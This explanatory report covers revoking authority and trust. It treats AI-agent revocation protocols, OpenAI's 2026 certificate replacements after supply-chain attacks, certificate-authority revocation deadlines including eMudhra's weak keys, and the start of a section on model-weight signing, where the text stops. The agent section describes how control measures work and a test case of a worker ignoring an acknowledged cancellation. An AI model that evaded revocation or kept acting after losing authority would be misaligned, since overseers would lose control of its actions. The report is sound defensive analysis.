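A gateway can block an agent's new calls while an earlier call is still waiting to run elsewhere. For example, an agent might schedule a bulk deletion with a cloud service for 2 a.m. The operator revokes the agent's authority at 6 p.m., every gateway confirms within a minute, and the monitor watches until 7 p.m., then reports that revocation was complete for that period. The cloud service may still delete the files at 2 a.m. if it doesn't check the agent's authority again. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only the listed gateways and calls, and only until the monitoring period ends.

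*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* sets a stricter test, which its authors call quiescence. Authority is quiescent when nothing issued or started under it can cause another protected action, and the system has a record of everything that got through before the block. The protocol reaches this state in three steps:

1. In the cut, the operator's system permanently retires the current version of the authority. It creates no more credentials or delegations under that version.
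2. Each service then installs a fence, a rule that refuses any further action under the retired version. Work that a service accepted before its fence was in place may still finish, but the service has to provide a receipt for it.
3. A verifier collects reports from all the registered services. It issues a certificate only if every fence is in place and the reports account for every relevant credential, task, timer and message.

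The verifier has to track messages between services as well as the services themselves. Otherwise, one service could send a job and then truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, while another truthfully reports an empty queue just before the job arrives. The job would still run. The protocol therefore gives each transfer a unique number and matches every sent message to a record of what happened to it.

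The result is "not quiescent" if work is known to be unfinished, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns either result into success. In the example above, no certificate could be issued until the cloud service had cancelled the deletion scheduled for 2 a.m. or blocked it with a fence.

The quiescence protocol also deals with a problem that VERA leaves open. If A gives C a job and then loses its authority, C might finish the job simply because B has authorized C for other work. Under the protocol, C can continue the job only if the system newly decides that B's authority covers it and records the switch. B's authority cannot expand what the job is allowed to do.

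Tests of a prototype covered 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both cases. It also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the service refused the action in both cases. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program using outdated records. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records.

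The tests ran locally with simulated actions and no outside services. They are good evidence that the prototype follows its design, but weak evidence that companies could use it. A payment provider or cloud scheduler would have to offer a suitable fence and receipts. A single uncooperative service would prevent a certificate from being issued, though the operator would at least know which service to investigate.

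### Expiry, push notices and a check at each action

An operator can withdraw delegated authority by letting credentials expire, pushing a notice to the services that accept them, or having those services check at each action that the credentials are still valid. Heartbeats are a fast form of expiry. The table gives estimates of how these methods would handle 1,000 sub-agents, each making calls at the rate in Deochake's OAuth test, or about 783 calls a second in total. These estimates assume that clocks agree and that the agents keep working until services refuse them.

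| Method | Longest delay | Calls during that delay | If a connection fails | Regular traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 2.8 million | Agents that cannot renew stop when their tokens expire | 0.3 renewals a second |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 235,000 | The same, but sooner | 3 renewals a second |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 31,000 | Agents that cannot reach their parent stop within 40 seconds | 100 heartbeats a second |
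| Push notice | Often seconds, but until expiry if a notice goes missing | Depends on delivery | Services that miss the notice keep accepting the agent | None until a revocation |
| Check at each action | Until the next call | None, apart from work already accepted | All agents stop, or services accept them without checking | 783 checks a second |

These estimates cover designs at very different stages. OAuth revocation and GitHub's controls are available in working products. The test results for heartbeats, VERA, the completion monitor and the quiescence protocol come only from their designers' own prototypes, though the completion study used some independently built software, including Keycloak. Products can also fall well short of their designs, as Google's slow deletion of API keys showed.

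Push has the lowest everyday overhead, but making it reliable takes extra messages. Liu and colleagues modeled a system of 1,000 gateways in which some notices went missing and gateways had a separate way to recover them. When 20% of gateways missed the notice, each wrongly allowed an average of 0.9 calls, compared with 50.5 if gateways relied on regularly checking a log. When half missed it, the recovery system still allowed only 1.7 wrongful calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway. This exceeded the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance, and they reported it as a failure. A company might reasonably accept the extra messages if one wrongful call could empty an account.

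Checking at each action seems the best choice for most agents with a reliable connection. The usual objection is the delay, which is small compared with the time agents already take. In Deochake's tests, each call to the language model took 1.3 to 8.9 seconds, so a 100-millisecond check would add 1% to 8%. Subramanian and Sengupta also consider the delay acceptable in most cases. In their example, a user cancels the token of an agent coordinating a holiday booking. When one of its sub-agents tries to reserve a hotel, the booking service follows the chain of delegation back, finds the cancelled token and refuses. This works only if the service checks the whole chain, because the sub-agent's own token may still be valid.

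Khan and Syed's design refuses an action if the information needed to check the delegation chain is missing or out of date. That makes sense for a bank transfer, but it could needlessly stop an agent that is only reading public web pages. An operator could require a live check for payments, deletions and new credentials, and accept a recent heartbeat for less risky work, so that agents could keep doing routine tasks through a short outage. The live check should happen when the service carries out the action, since an agent may have scheduled a payment hours before losing its authority.

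## OpenAI's two replacements of its app signing certificates

Revoking a popular app's signing certificate can stop the app on every computer that has it, whereas cutting off an agent stops only that agent's work. A developer who suspects a certificate theft therefore has a strong reason to wait before revoking. OpenAI faced this choice twice in the spring of 2026, when malicious code got near the keys that sign its desktop apps. Both times, it immediately blocked part of what a thief could do but delayed full revocation for about a month.

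### A malicious library in the signing process

OpenAI uses an automated workflow on GitHub to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT, the Atlas web browser, and the desktop and command-line versions of its coding agent, Codex. On 31 March the workflow downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a free library that programs use to make web requests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that attackers had taken over a lead maintainer's account and published two versions that installed a remote-control program. The malicious versions were online for only a few hours.

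OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the incident to two configuration mistakes. The workflow referred to a component by a label that can later point to different code, rather than by a fingerprint of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, and one day would probably have been enough to avoid the malicious versions.

The workflow had access to OpenAI's signing certificate, a term OpenAI uses loosely to include the matching private key. A thief would want the key, since the certificate itself is public. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the key, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the key. Malware that finished before then could not have copied it. OpenAI did not publish the timings, so outsiders cannot check this reasoning. The company hired a forensics firm and treated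 the certificate as compromised anyway. It announced the incident on 10 April and set full revocation for 8 May.

### A second exposure, three days after the first revocation

On 11 May a group known as TeamPCP began publishing malicious versions of software packages, including TanStack, another popular set of libraries. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that the attackers used the projects' legitimate publishing workflows, with valid identities. Checking where a package came from may therefore have given little protection. The malware stole credentials and infected two OpenAI employees' computers.

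OpenAI confirmed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that "only limited credential material" had been taken from the code repositories those employees could access. The repositories held signing keys for its apps on macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. OpenAI did not say whether the stolen material included any of these keys, but the evidence of theft was stronger than in April. OpenAI announced the incident on 13 May and said it would revoke the macOS certificate on 12 June. Windows and iOS users did not need to do anything.

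OpenAI had started to introduce a minimum package age after the Axios incident, but the two computers did not have the new settings yet. According to OpenAI, those settings would have prevented the download.

| | Axios incident | TanStack incident |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest exposure | 31 March | 11 May |
| Announcement | 10 April | 13 May |
| Date set for full revocation | 8 May | 12 June |
| Exposure to announcement | 10 days | 2 days |
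| Announcement to revocation | 28 days | 30 days |
| Exposure to revocation | 38 days | 32 days |

OpenAI chose most of this delay. The wait after the announcement made up 74% of the first exposure window and 94% of the second. In the 73 days between 31 March and 12 June, a possibly stolen macOS certificate was valid for all but about three days.

The certificate that OpenAI replaced in May was almost certainly the one it had issued in April after the Axios incident. OpenAI doesn't say so, but its version numbers suggest it. The first ChatGPT version signed with the April certificate was 1.2026.051, and the last version signed with the certificate replaced in May was a later one, 1.2026.118. AppleInsider gives that last version as 1.2026.125, which is also later. The Codex and Atlas version numbers are in the same order. The dates also fit, because OpenAI had scheduled the original certificate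 for full revocation on 8 May and would have had no reason to revoke it again in June.

The replacement had lasted about a month when attackers reached the place where OpenAI kept its key. Users who had updated their apps by 8 May had to update them again. Rotation protects the owner only if the new key is harder to steal than the old one, and OpenAI was still working to secure the new one.

### How macOS decides whether to run an app

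macOS checks downloaded software with a feature called Gatekeeper. Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* describes the checks on an app from outside the App Store, which include the developer's identity and Apple's own approval. Together with revocation, they work as follows:

1. The developer signs the app with a private key. macOS uses the matching certificate to confirm who signed the app and that nobody has altered it since.
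2. The developer also submits each new version to Apple for notarization. Apple scans it for known malicious content and, if it finds none, records its approval. macOS looks for this approval.
3. macOS checks whether the certificate is still valid or has been revoked.

Gatekeeper also asks the user to approve downloaded software before it opens for the first time.

*OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library, warned that a thief could create fake OpenAI apps and trick devices into accepting them. The signature would pass the first check, but the thief would still need Apple's approval.

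### Why OpenAI could delay full revocation

A thief with a stolen signing key can sign malware offline, but must submit it to Apple for notarization, which Apple can refuse. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Apple enforces the block on its side, so users' Macs need no changes, and apps that Apple has already notarized aren't affected.

| App | Before the block | After the block | After full revocation |
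|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, old certificate, already notarized | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Genuine, new certificate, notarized | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Forged, old certificate, never notarized | Blocked unless the user bypasses the warning | Blocked unless the user bypasses the warning | Blocked |
| Forged, old certificate, notarized before the block | Runs | Runs | Blocked |

The case in the last row would have been the most dangerous. In the Axios incident, the workflow also held the material OpenAI uses to request notarization, so a thief who copied everything could have submitted malware in OpenAI's name. Apple's scan looks for known malware and might miss new malware. A block imposed on 10 April would not have stopped malware that Apple had approved on 2 April. OpenAI says it reviewed every notarization made with the exposed material and found only ones it expected. Its decision to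 wait depended heavily on that review being right.

The third row describes the risk that remained. macOS blocks software without notarization by default, but a user can override the block. In *Antigravity IDE v2.5.5 (darwin-arm) failing Apple Notarization / Gatekeeper check*, a user of a Google programming tool quotes the warning that Apple "could not verify" that the app is free of malware. This is much milder than a warning that the app contains malware. An attacker could send victims a fake ChatGPT installer with instructions for overriding the block, and anyone who inspected the signature would find OpenAI's name on it.

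Companies that let employees run only approved apps face a related risk. OpenAI told companies that approval lists based on its Team ID, Apple's identifier for a developer, might need no changes, while lists based on the certificate's fingerprint would. Team ID rules save work because the old and new certificates share the same Team ID, but for the same reason, a Team ID rule alone can't distinguish an app signed with the stolen key from a genuine one. A fingerprint rule blocks apps signed with the stolen key once the company removes the old fingerprint.

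OpenAI gave much the same reason both times for delaying revocation. Revoking the old certificate might make macOS block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with it, and a delay would let users update through the apps' built-in updaters. An app that can't open can't update itself, so its user has to find a new copy on the web and may download a fake one. OpenAI also said it was working with its partners to watch for misuse, and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found malicious activity.

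### Whether OpenAI should have revoked at once

OpenAI's promise to act on misuse offers limited protection because some misuse would be hard to detect. OpenAI and Apple can see attempts to notarize a forged app, but they may see nothing if a thief skips notarization and sends the app to a few chosen people with instructions for bypassing the warning. The group that SecurityWeek links to the Axios attack is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency, and one successful infection at the right company could pay for the operation. OpenAI might learn of the forgery only after the theft. It had also published the revocation date, so a thief would know how long the key would remain useful.

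The argument for immediate revocation was stronger in May. The attackers had definitely taken some credentials, and on the day OpenAI announced the incident, TeamPCP was already offering to sell code stolen from Mistral, another AI company. The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* reports that the group had used a stolen Amazon key to breach the European Commission the month before. If OpenAI's signing keys were among the stolen credentials, a buyer could have had them within days. Industry rules give issuers of website certificates far less time to revoke them after a key compromise.

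Attackers can persuade some Mac users to follow instructions that get around Apple's protections. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* described fake Codex pages, promoted through stolen advertising accounts, that got people to paste commands into their Macs and so install password-stealing software. Revoking OpenAI's certificate would probably not have stopped this scheme, because pasted commands don't need a stolen certificate.

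Immediate revocation would also certainly have caused widespread harm. Everyone with an older version of an app could have lost access to it without warning, including programmers in the middle of using Codex. Many would have searched for a replacement at the same moment, when fake download pages work best.

Suppose one million people have the old apps, 80% of them would update during the waiting period, and an unexpected block would waste ten minutes of each person's time. Waiting would then save about 133,000 hours in total. Against that saving, suppose a thief with the key would infect 200 people whom full revocation would have protected.

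| Chance that the thief has the key | Expected infections from waiting | Harm per infection at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | About 13,300 hours |
| 50% | 100 | About 1,330 hours |

At 5%, each infection would have to do harm equivalent to more than six years of full-time work for immediate revocation to make sense. At 50%, the figure is about eight months. An ordinary infection on a home computer would rarely reach either level, but one on the computer of someone who controls a company's servers or cryptocurrency easily could.

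Waiting seems reasonable in April, when OpenAI had specific grounds for thinking the key was safe. It is harder to justify in May, when the evidence of theft was stronger, yet OpenAI allowed two more days than before. Thirty days was probably too long. People who use an app every day can update within a few days, and those who haven't opened it for two weeks may not open it in the next two either, so each extra day helps fewer users while a thief could still use the key. OpenAI could have tracked how many active users still had old versions and revoked the certificate once that number stopped falling quickly.

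OpenAI's reports that it found no misuse are reassuring, but it published both notices at the start of the waiting period, so they don't cover any later misuse of the keys.

### What happened when revocation took effect

The disruption on 8 May went further than OpenAI had predicted. OpenAI had warned that older versions might stop working, but described the block as affecting new downloads and first launches. heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that macOS also told people that an app they had already been using contained malware, and moved it to the trash. The warning sometimes appeared without anyone opening the app, for example just after a restart. The site's editors saw this happen with Atlas. Users who had installed the updates had no trouble.

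AppleInsider attributes the warnings to XProtect, macOS's built-in malware protection, and says users around the world reported them. OpenAI had announced the deadline through notices in its apps, so people who had not opened the apps for a month could not have seen them. Users could fix the problem by downloading a new copy of the app from OpenAI.

That may not have worked for everyone at first. In *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, a post on Apple's support forum, Matiello11 (2026) reports that macOS deleted a copy of Atlas that had been installed for months, then deleted a new installer downloaded from OpenAI's website. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it could mean that the site was still offering an installer signed with the old certificate. Other users suggested causes such as a damaged download or a false alarm, and none mentioned the revocation. They also pointed to the "Open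 Anyway" button in the Mac's settings, but cautioned the user to be certain the file was genuine.

In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user who had lost Codex suspected a feud between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple engineer answered with a link to OpenAI's notice about the Axios incident.

The wording of the warning caused much of this confusion. As Hardwareluxx notes, it doesn't clearly distinguish malware from software whose signature is no longer valid. People who learn that their "malware" was a genuine copy of ChatGPT may take the next warning less seriously, and the main remaining risk while OpenAI waited was that users would bypass a warning. A message that the developer had withdrawn this version, with advice to download a new one from its official site, would have been more accurate and useful.

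### Why revocation blocks genuine apps as well

macOS blocked genuine apps because a signature shows which key made it but not who was using the key. Suppose OpenAI signs a version of ChatGPT on 1 February and a thief steals the key on 31 March. On 15 April the thief signs a fake version, having first set the computer's clock back to 1 February. Both signatures are mathematically valid, and both files carry the same date. A verifier that knows only that the key is compromised can't tell them apart, so it has to accept both or refuse both.

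A trusted timestamp can separate them. When the developer signs an app, an independent service receives a fingerprint of the signature, adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. The thief can't obtain a February timestamp in April without also compromising that service. The verifier can then apply a simple rule:

*accept a signature from a revoked key only if its trusted timestamp is earlier than the theft*

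Under this rule, the February version of ChatGPT would keep working after revocation, but the thief's April version would not. OpenAI could have revoked the affected certificates on the day it announced each incident, with far less disruption. Versions signed between the theft and the revocation would still stop working, because a thief could also have obtained timestamps in that period.

The rule depends on knowing when the theft happened. If OpenAI had chosen 10 April, the date of its announcement, as the cutoff for the Axios incident, anything a thief signed in the previous ten days would still have been accepted as valid. A cautious developer would choose the earliest date the theft could have happened, which was 31 March for the first incident and 11 May for the second. A developer who discovers a theft months late may have no reliable date to use. Signatures on model files have the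 same problem.

Verifiers also have to apply the rule, and macOS blocked the older versions of OpenAI's apps on 8 May, whatever timestamps they carried. Apple's notarization records could serve a similar purpose to timestamps, since they show which versions Apple approved before the theft, and OpenAI had already checked them for entries it did not recognize. If Macs had kept running those versions and refused everything else signed with the old key, with no option to bypass the block, they would have stopped the forgeries without moving genuine copies to the trash.

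## Certificate authority deadlines: DigiCert and eMudhra

OpenAI could choose when to fully revoke its signing certificates, and both times it allowed about a month. Certificate authorities (CAs), the companies that check who controls a website and then sign a certificate for it, have far less freedom. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of CAs and browser makers, sets deadlines for revoking these certificates, and browser makers can stop trusting a CA that misses a deadline.

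A browser accepts a website's certificate if it can follow a chain of signatures back to a root, a certificate that the browser or operating system already trusts:

*root → intermediate → website*

CAs use intermediate certificates for everyday signing so they can keep the root's key locked away. Anyone who holds the key to an intermediate for website certificates can issue a certificate for almost any site, including sites whose owners have never heard of that CA.

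### How long an issuer may take

The Forum's time limits depend on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised key of a website certificate | 24 hours | The CA obtains evidence of the compromise |
| Unreliable check of who controls the website | 24 hours | The CA obtains evidence that the check was unreliable |
| Certificate that breaks the rules in a lesser way | 5 days, with 24 hours recommended | The CA becomes aware of the fault |
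| Compromised key of an intermediate | 7 days | The CA that signed the intermediate obtains evidence |
| Compromised key of a code-signing certificate | 24 hours, though a platform maker may ask for a delay | The CA obtains evidence of the compromise |

The website rules, in *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, make revocation optional for very short-lived certificates, which soon expire anyway. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) introduced the five-day limit. Before that, CAs had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours for any of the 15 listed faults, even when nobody was about to misuse it, which could harm customers who needed longer to replace it.

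A compromised intermediate key is much more dangerous than a compromised website key, but the deadline in *Reasons for Revoking a Subordinate CA Certificate* is seven times as long as the one for a website's certificate. This is probably because revoking an intermediate invalidates every certificate beneath it, which can take thousands of working websites offline.

These deadlines cover only the middle of the exposure window, from when the CA receives evidence of a compromise to when it publishes the revocation. A thief can hold a key for a year before that evidence arrives without the CA breaking any rule. The CA can also meet the deadline even if some verifiers never read the revocation.

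CAs also miss deadlines. The Indian company eMudhra sells certificates under the emSign brand. In *emSign PKI Services* (naveen.ml), it reported taking more than 24 hours to revoke four certificates after a researcher warned that their keys might be compromised. It blamed an internal process failure and, to a lesser extent, a customer who did not respond.

Browser makers enforce the rules by withdrawing trust, which can end a CA's business in website certificates. Google stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large CA, after "a consistent pattern of unmet commitments" (Chrome Root Program, *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*). In 2025 it announced that it would do the same to Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Google requires a CA's value to Chrome users to exceed the risk of keeping it (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025).

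### DigiCert and the missing underscore

DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, had trouble meeting these deadlines twice in 2024. In May it reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that it would miss the five-day limit for revoking some certificates that broke the rules. It planned to revoke many of them on 11 May and the rest later.

In July, DigiCert found a fault that required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. A customer can prove control of a domain by adding a DNS record whose name contains a random value from DigiCert. In one version of this check, the name has to start with an underscore. Some services let strangers register ordinary names under a shared domain but reserve names with underscores, so the underscore helps show that the domain's owner created the record. Part of DigiCert's system had left out the underscore since August 2019.

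Abuse was unlikely, because an attacker could have exploited this only on certain services and only by registering exactly the right random name, but the rules made no exception for low risk. On 29 July DigiCert told customers that it would revoke the affected certificates by 19:30 UTC the next day. The revocation covered 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

Many customers said they could not replace their certificates in time, including some that ran telephone networks, cloud services and health systems. Alegeus, which handles payments from health benefit accounts, sued DigiCert and won a temporary court order on 30 July blocking the revocation of its certificates. DigiCert then extended the deadline from 24 hours to five days for customers in exceptional circumstances, with a final cutoff of 3 August at 19:30 UTC.

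The original deadline was hard to justify by the danger alone, since the fault had existed for almost five years. The better argument for a fixed deadline is that a CA is paid by the customers who want a delay. If it could judge how serious a fault was, it would have a reason to call most faults minor. The court order exposed a weakness in this system, because browser makers can punish a CA for missing a deadline that a judge has forbidden it to meet.

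DigiCert now tells customers on its support pages that the same deadlines apply to a single certificate and to a mass revocation. Customers who are prepared can replace certificates quickly. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) revoked 770 faulty certificates about 34 hours after starting its investigation. However, its report mentions only one affected customer, which made the job much easier than contacting thousands.

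### Shorter certificate lifetimes

The Forum has since voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates. Encryption Consulting dates the vote to 14 April 2025. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029.

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when a verifier ignores revocation. Someone who stole the key to a newly issued certificate could once use it against such a verifier for up to 398 days. The final limit reduces that to 47 days. If theft is equally likely at any point in a certificate's life, the average time left after a theft falls from about 199 days to less than 24.

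Shorter lifetimes could also make emergencies like DigiCert's easier to handle. A company with 12 certificates that each last 47 days must make more than 90 replacements a year, which is a strong reason to automate them. The same software can then replace all 12 early if the CA has to revoke them, although equipment that someone must update by hand will still cause trouble.

The new limits apply to website certificates, not to intermediate certificates, which usually last for years. A thief with an intermediate's key can issue a new website certificate whenever the old one expires.

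### Eight keys smaller than 256

On 17 October 2026 a security researcher known as Wayne reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates, six for website certificates and two for code signing. As proof, he signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key.

These keys use elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a CA chooses a secret number and multiplies a publicly known point on a curve by it:

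*public key = private number × starting point*

The private number should be random and up to 116 digits long, so nobody can find it by trial and error. All eight of eMudhra's were below 256, and one was 4. An attacker could multiply the starting point by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and would match the public key after at most 255 attempts. Scott Helme, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), recovered all eight on his laptop in less than a second. eMudhra said the researcher may have used AI-assisted techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*, but trying so few values hardly requires them.

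The error dates from 30 April 2025, when eMudhra created 16 key pairs on secure hardware. It planned to move them to different hardware at new sites in the United States and Europe, and its engineers wrote a script to rehearse the transfer. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that one line of the script kept only the first byte of each 48-byte elliptic-curve key. The original keys were sound, but the damaged copies had almost identical labels, and staff sent the copies to be certified.

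Nobody tested the strength of the certified keys or compared them with the originals. Mahadik (2026) reports in *eMudhra security incident* that, by eMudhra's own account, either check would have caught the mistake. The certificates still passed two annual audits. Sectigo, another CA, had cross-signed all eight in May 2025, so a verifier could also accept the weak keys through a Sectigo root.

eMudhra may have missed an early warning. On 3 June 2025 Sectigo told it that the signatures on revocation lists for six of its intermediates were failing. emSign (2025) reports that its email system quarantined the message, so it missed the 24-hour limit for a reply. eMudhra (2025) then found that it had signed the lists with the wrong keys. Lists signed with the strong original keys would fail in just this way against certificates containing the weak copies. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links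 the two incidents without establishing a common cause. If there was one, comparing the keys in June 2025 would have exposed the flaw 16 months sooner.

Once eMudhra knew, it revoked all eight certificates within 14 hours, according to The Tribune's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident*, well under the seven-day limit. The decision was easier than DigiCert's because eMudhra had never issued a customer certificate from any of the eight, so revoking them broke no websites. But verifiers still had to learn of the revocation, and it had no effect on many of them.

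### When each verifier stopped trusting the keys

The dates for browsers and operating systems come mainly from *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the public site about the incident. Those for macOS command-line tools come from hoakley's *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (2026).

| Verifier | Date in 2026 | Time after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 17 October | 2 hours 53 minutes |
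| Chrome | 17 October | Same day |
| Apple's own security software, used by Safari and Mail | 19 October | 2 days |
| Android | 19 October | 2 days |
| Microsoft platforms | 20 October | 3 days |
| Command-line tools on macOS 15, 26 and 27 | 9 November | 23 days |
| Command-line tools on macOS 10.15 to 14 | 20 November | 34 days |
| Command-line tools on macOS 10.14 and earlier | When the owner edits a file by hand | No fixed date |

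The last four rows give the dates when protection became available or began to reach users, and some computers will have received it later.

Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates quickly because their makers can push a certificate blocklist to installed browsers. Mozilla says it received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the intermediates at 22:59 (Jackson, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*). Users didn't have to update or restart Firefox. Mozilla also released new versions for people whose settings prevent the browser from receiving the list, according to Mint (2026).

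Chrome used its much smaller hand-picked list, which was enough because the danger was obvious. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the public keys, not just particular certificates, so one entry covered both eMudhra's certificate and Sectigo's cross-signed version of it.

Other software often has no such list. The macOS version of curl, a tool for fetching data from the web, reads a file of trusted roots stored on the computer. This file can't be used to reject one intermediate while still trusting the root above it. The file contains no intermediates, because a website sends its intermediate certificate each time a program connects. A Mac with software from 2019 could therefore accept an intermediate created in 2025.

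To protect these programs, someone must remove the root from the file and get the new file onto every computer. The root list's maintainers publish a new version, then an operating system maker tests and packages it, and the computer's owner installs it. The curl project offered a corrected file dated 20 October, and Apple's updates for its bundled tools came 20 days later. For older versions of macOS, Apple changed the file through its malware remover, which runs in the background. That suggests Apple could have changed the file on newer Macs without waiting for a full system update, though changing a system file remotely carries its own risks.

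Some programs, including those written in the Go programming language, contain their own copy of the certificate-checking code. The Go team released versions that reject the weak intermediates, but developers still had to rebuild each existing Go program and send it to users. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer quoted in Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026), warned that the cleanup could be harder than the one after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed secrets on many of the world's web servers.

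AI agents are more likely to resemble curl than a browser in this respect. Many are written in Python or run on Node.js, both of which needed updates. An agent packaged with an old root list in September could keep trusting the weak keys until someone rebuilt the package. An attacker who controlled its network connection could then impersonate a model provider, and the agent would send its API key in its first request.

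The public site includes test pages that let anyone check whether a program still accepts the weak intermediates.

Mozilla and Google also had to decide whom to tell, and when. They blocked the intermediates on 17 October, the makers of other root lists learned of the problem on 19 October, and Mozilla announced it on 20 October. Cloudflare learned of it about 45 hours after the original report. Earlier publication would have helped operators who could act at once, but it would also have let anyone recover the keys while Apple and Microsoft were still exposed. The delay seems justified, given how easy the attack was.

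### Removing a root

Jackson told other operators that their software needed no change if it reliably checked revocation and refused a certificate when it couldn't get an answer. Otherwise, they should block the specific intermediates if they could, or consider removing the roots that had signed them if they couldn't. On 20 October, Mozilla removed the roots from the list it shares with other software, although Firefox users no longer needed the change. Google scheduled the same removal in Chrome for 27 October.

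Removing a root rejects sound certificates along with dangerous ones. eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. According to The Indian Express (2026), the Indian government's computer emergency team warned that legitimate websites might stop working. Verifiers that also trusted the old Sectigo root could still accept eMudhra certificates through Sectigo's cross-signatures, even after eMudhra's root was removed. Sectigo revoked those cross-signatures, but this helped only software that checks for revocation.

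The browser makers at first kept a second eMudhra root while they asked the company how it handled its other keys. On 19 October eMudhra said that eight intermediates using RSA, another kind of cryptography, were unaffected. On 7 November it revoked them too. The script had left their private keys in an ordinary computer's memory, although it had not shortened them, and eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own rules. This time customers lost working certificates. Mahadik reports that eMudhra listed 195, of which 130 came from a single intermediate and covered sites including universities and a county.

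Google's Chrome Root Program said in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. Chrome would therefore reject certificates under the second root that were first publicly logged after a set date, but accept those logged earlier until they expired. A CA could backdate a certificate, so the log's date serves the same purpose as a trusted timestamp on an app.

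Microsoft and Apple were stricter than Google. Microsoft planned to remove all ten remaining eMudhra roots from 16 November, and Apple planned to stop trusting them on 30 November. Google's approach spared customers a second sudden replacement, but it relied on nobody having misused the remaining keys before the cutoff.

### Whether anyone used the weak keys

Nobody has found a case of misuse. The evidence is strong for browsers and weak for almost everything else.

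Under a system called Certificate Transparency, Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari accept a website certificate only if it comes with proof that a public log has recorded it. To fool these browsers, an attacker would have had to record the forged certificate in a public log. The logs contain no website certificates from the weak intermediates for the period between their creation and the report. Users of these browsers were therefore almost certainly safe, even though the keys had been easy to recover for almost 18 months.

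Many other programs don't require this proof, so an attacker targeting one could have kept the forged certificate out of the logs. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse on its own services, which are only part of the internet. The attacker would also have needed to intercept the connection between the victim and the real website, so secret attacks on a few targets are more plausible than widespread theft.

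The public logs record website certificates, so they can't be used to check for misuse of the two code-signing intermediates. Windows trusted those intermediates until Microsoft blocked them, so an attacker could have issued a code-signing certificate in a software company's name and used it to sign Windows malware. Investigators would probably have to find the malware to learn that the certificate existed.

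Helme described the key as "effectively public from the day the certificate existed", so unlike most thefts, this one left little hope of identifying the thief or when the key was taken. The last automatic fix for macOS came 569 days after the keys were created. The problem went unnoticed for 535 of those days, and eMudhra took about 14 hours to revoke the certificates. Revoking them instantly would have shortened the 569 days by only about 0.1%.

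### What the failure cost eMudhra

On 22 October eMudhra announced that it would stop selling website certificates worldwide. It cited the incident, rising compliance costs and competition from free certificates, and said the business brought in about 1% of its revenue. Its shares fell 20% that day, to ₹345.25, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026), and more than 3% further the next day.

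eMudhra's shares fell 20% over a problem affecting 1% of its revenue, which suggests that investors feared for the rest of the company. eMudhra also sells electronic signatures and identity systems, including in India's national digital signature scheme, and customers buy these because they trust it to look after keys. The company says that its Indian business runs on separate infrastructure and was not affected. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reports that the Indian government ordered an investigation, and eMudhra hired the accounting firm KPMG for an independent review due by 4 December.

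eMudhra offered free replacement certificates through its partners, but its customers still had to install them. Those under the first root had one week between Google's announcement and the date when Chrome was due to start rejecting their websites.

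## Revoking the signature on model weights

Developers can sign model weights much as OpenAI signs its apps, so anyone who downloads a model can check who published it and whether someone has altered it since. A Mac checks an app's signature automatically, but software that runs models usually loads the weights without checking their signature. Revoking a model's signature therefore protects only users who have set up a check and keep it up to date.

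### How a model signature works

A model is usually a folder of files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works in four steps:

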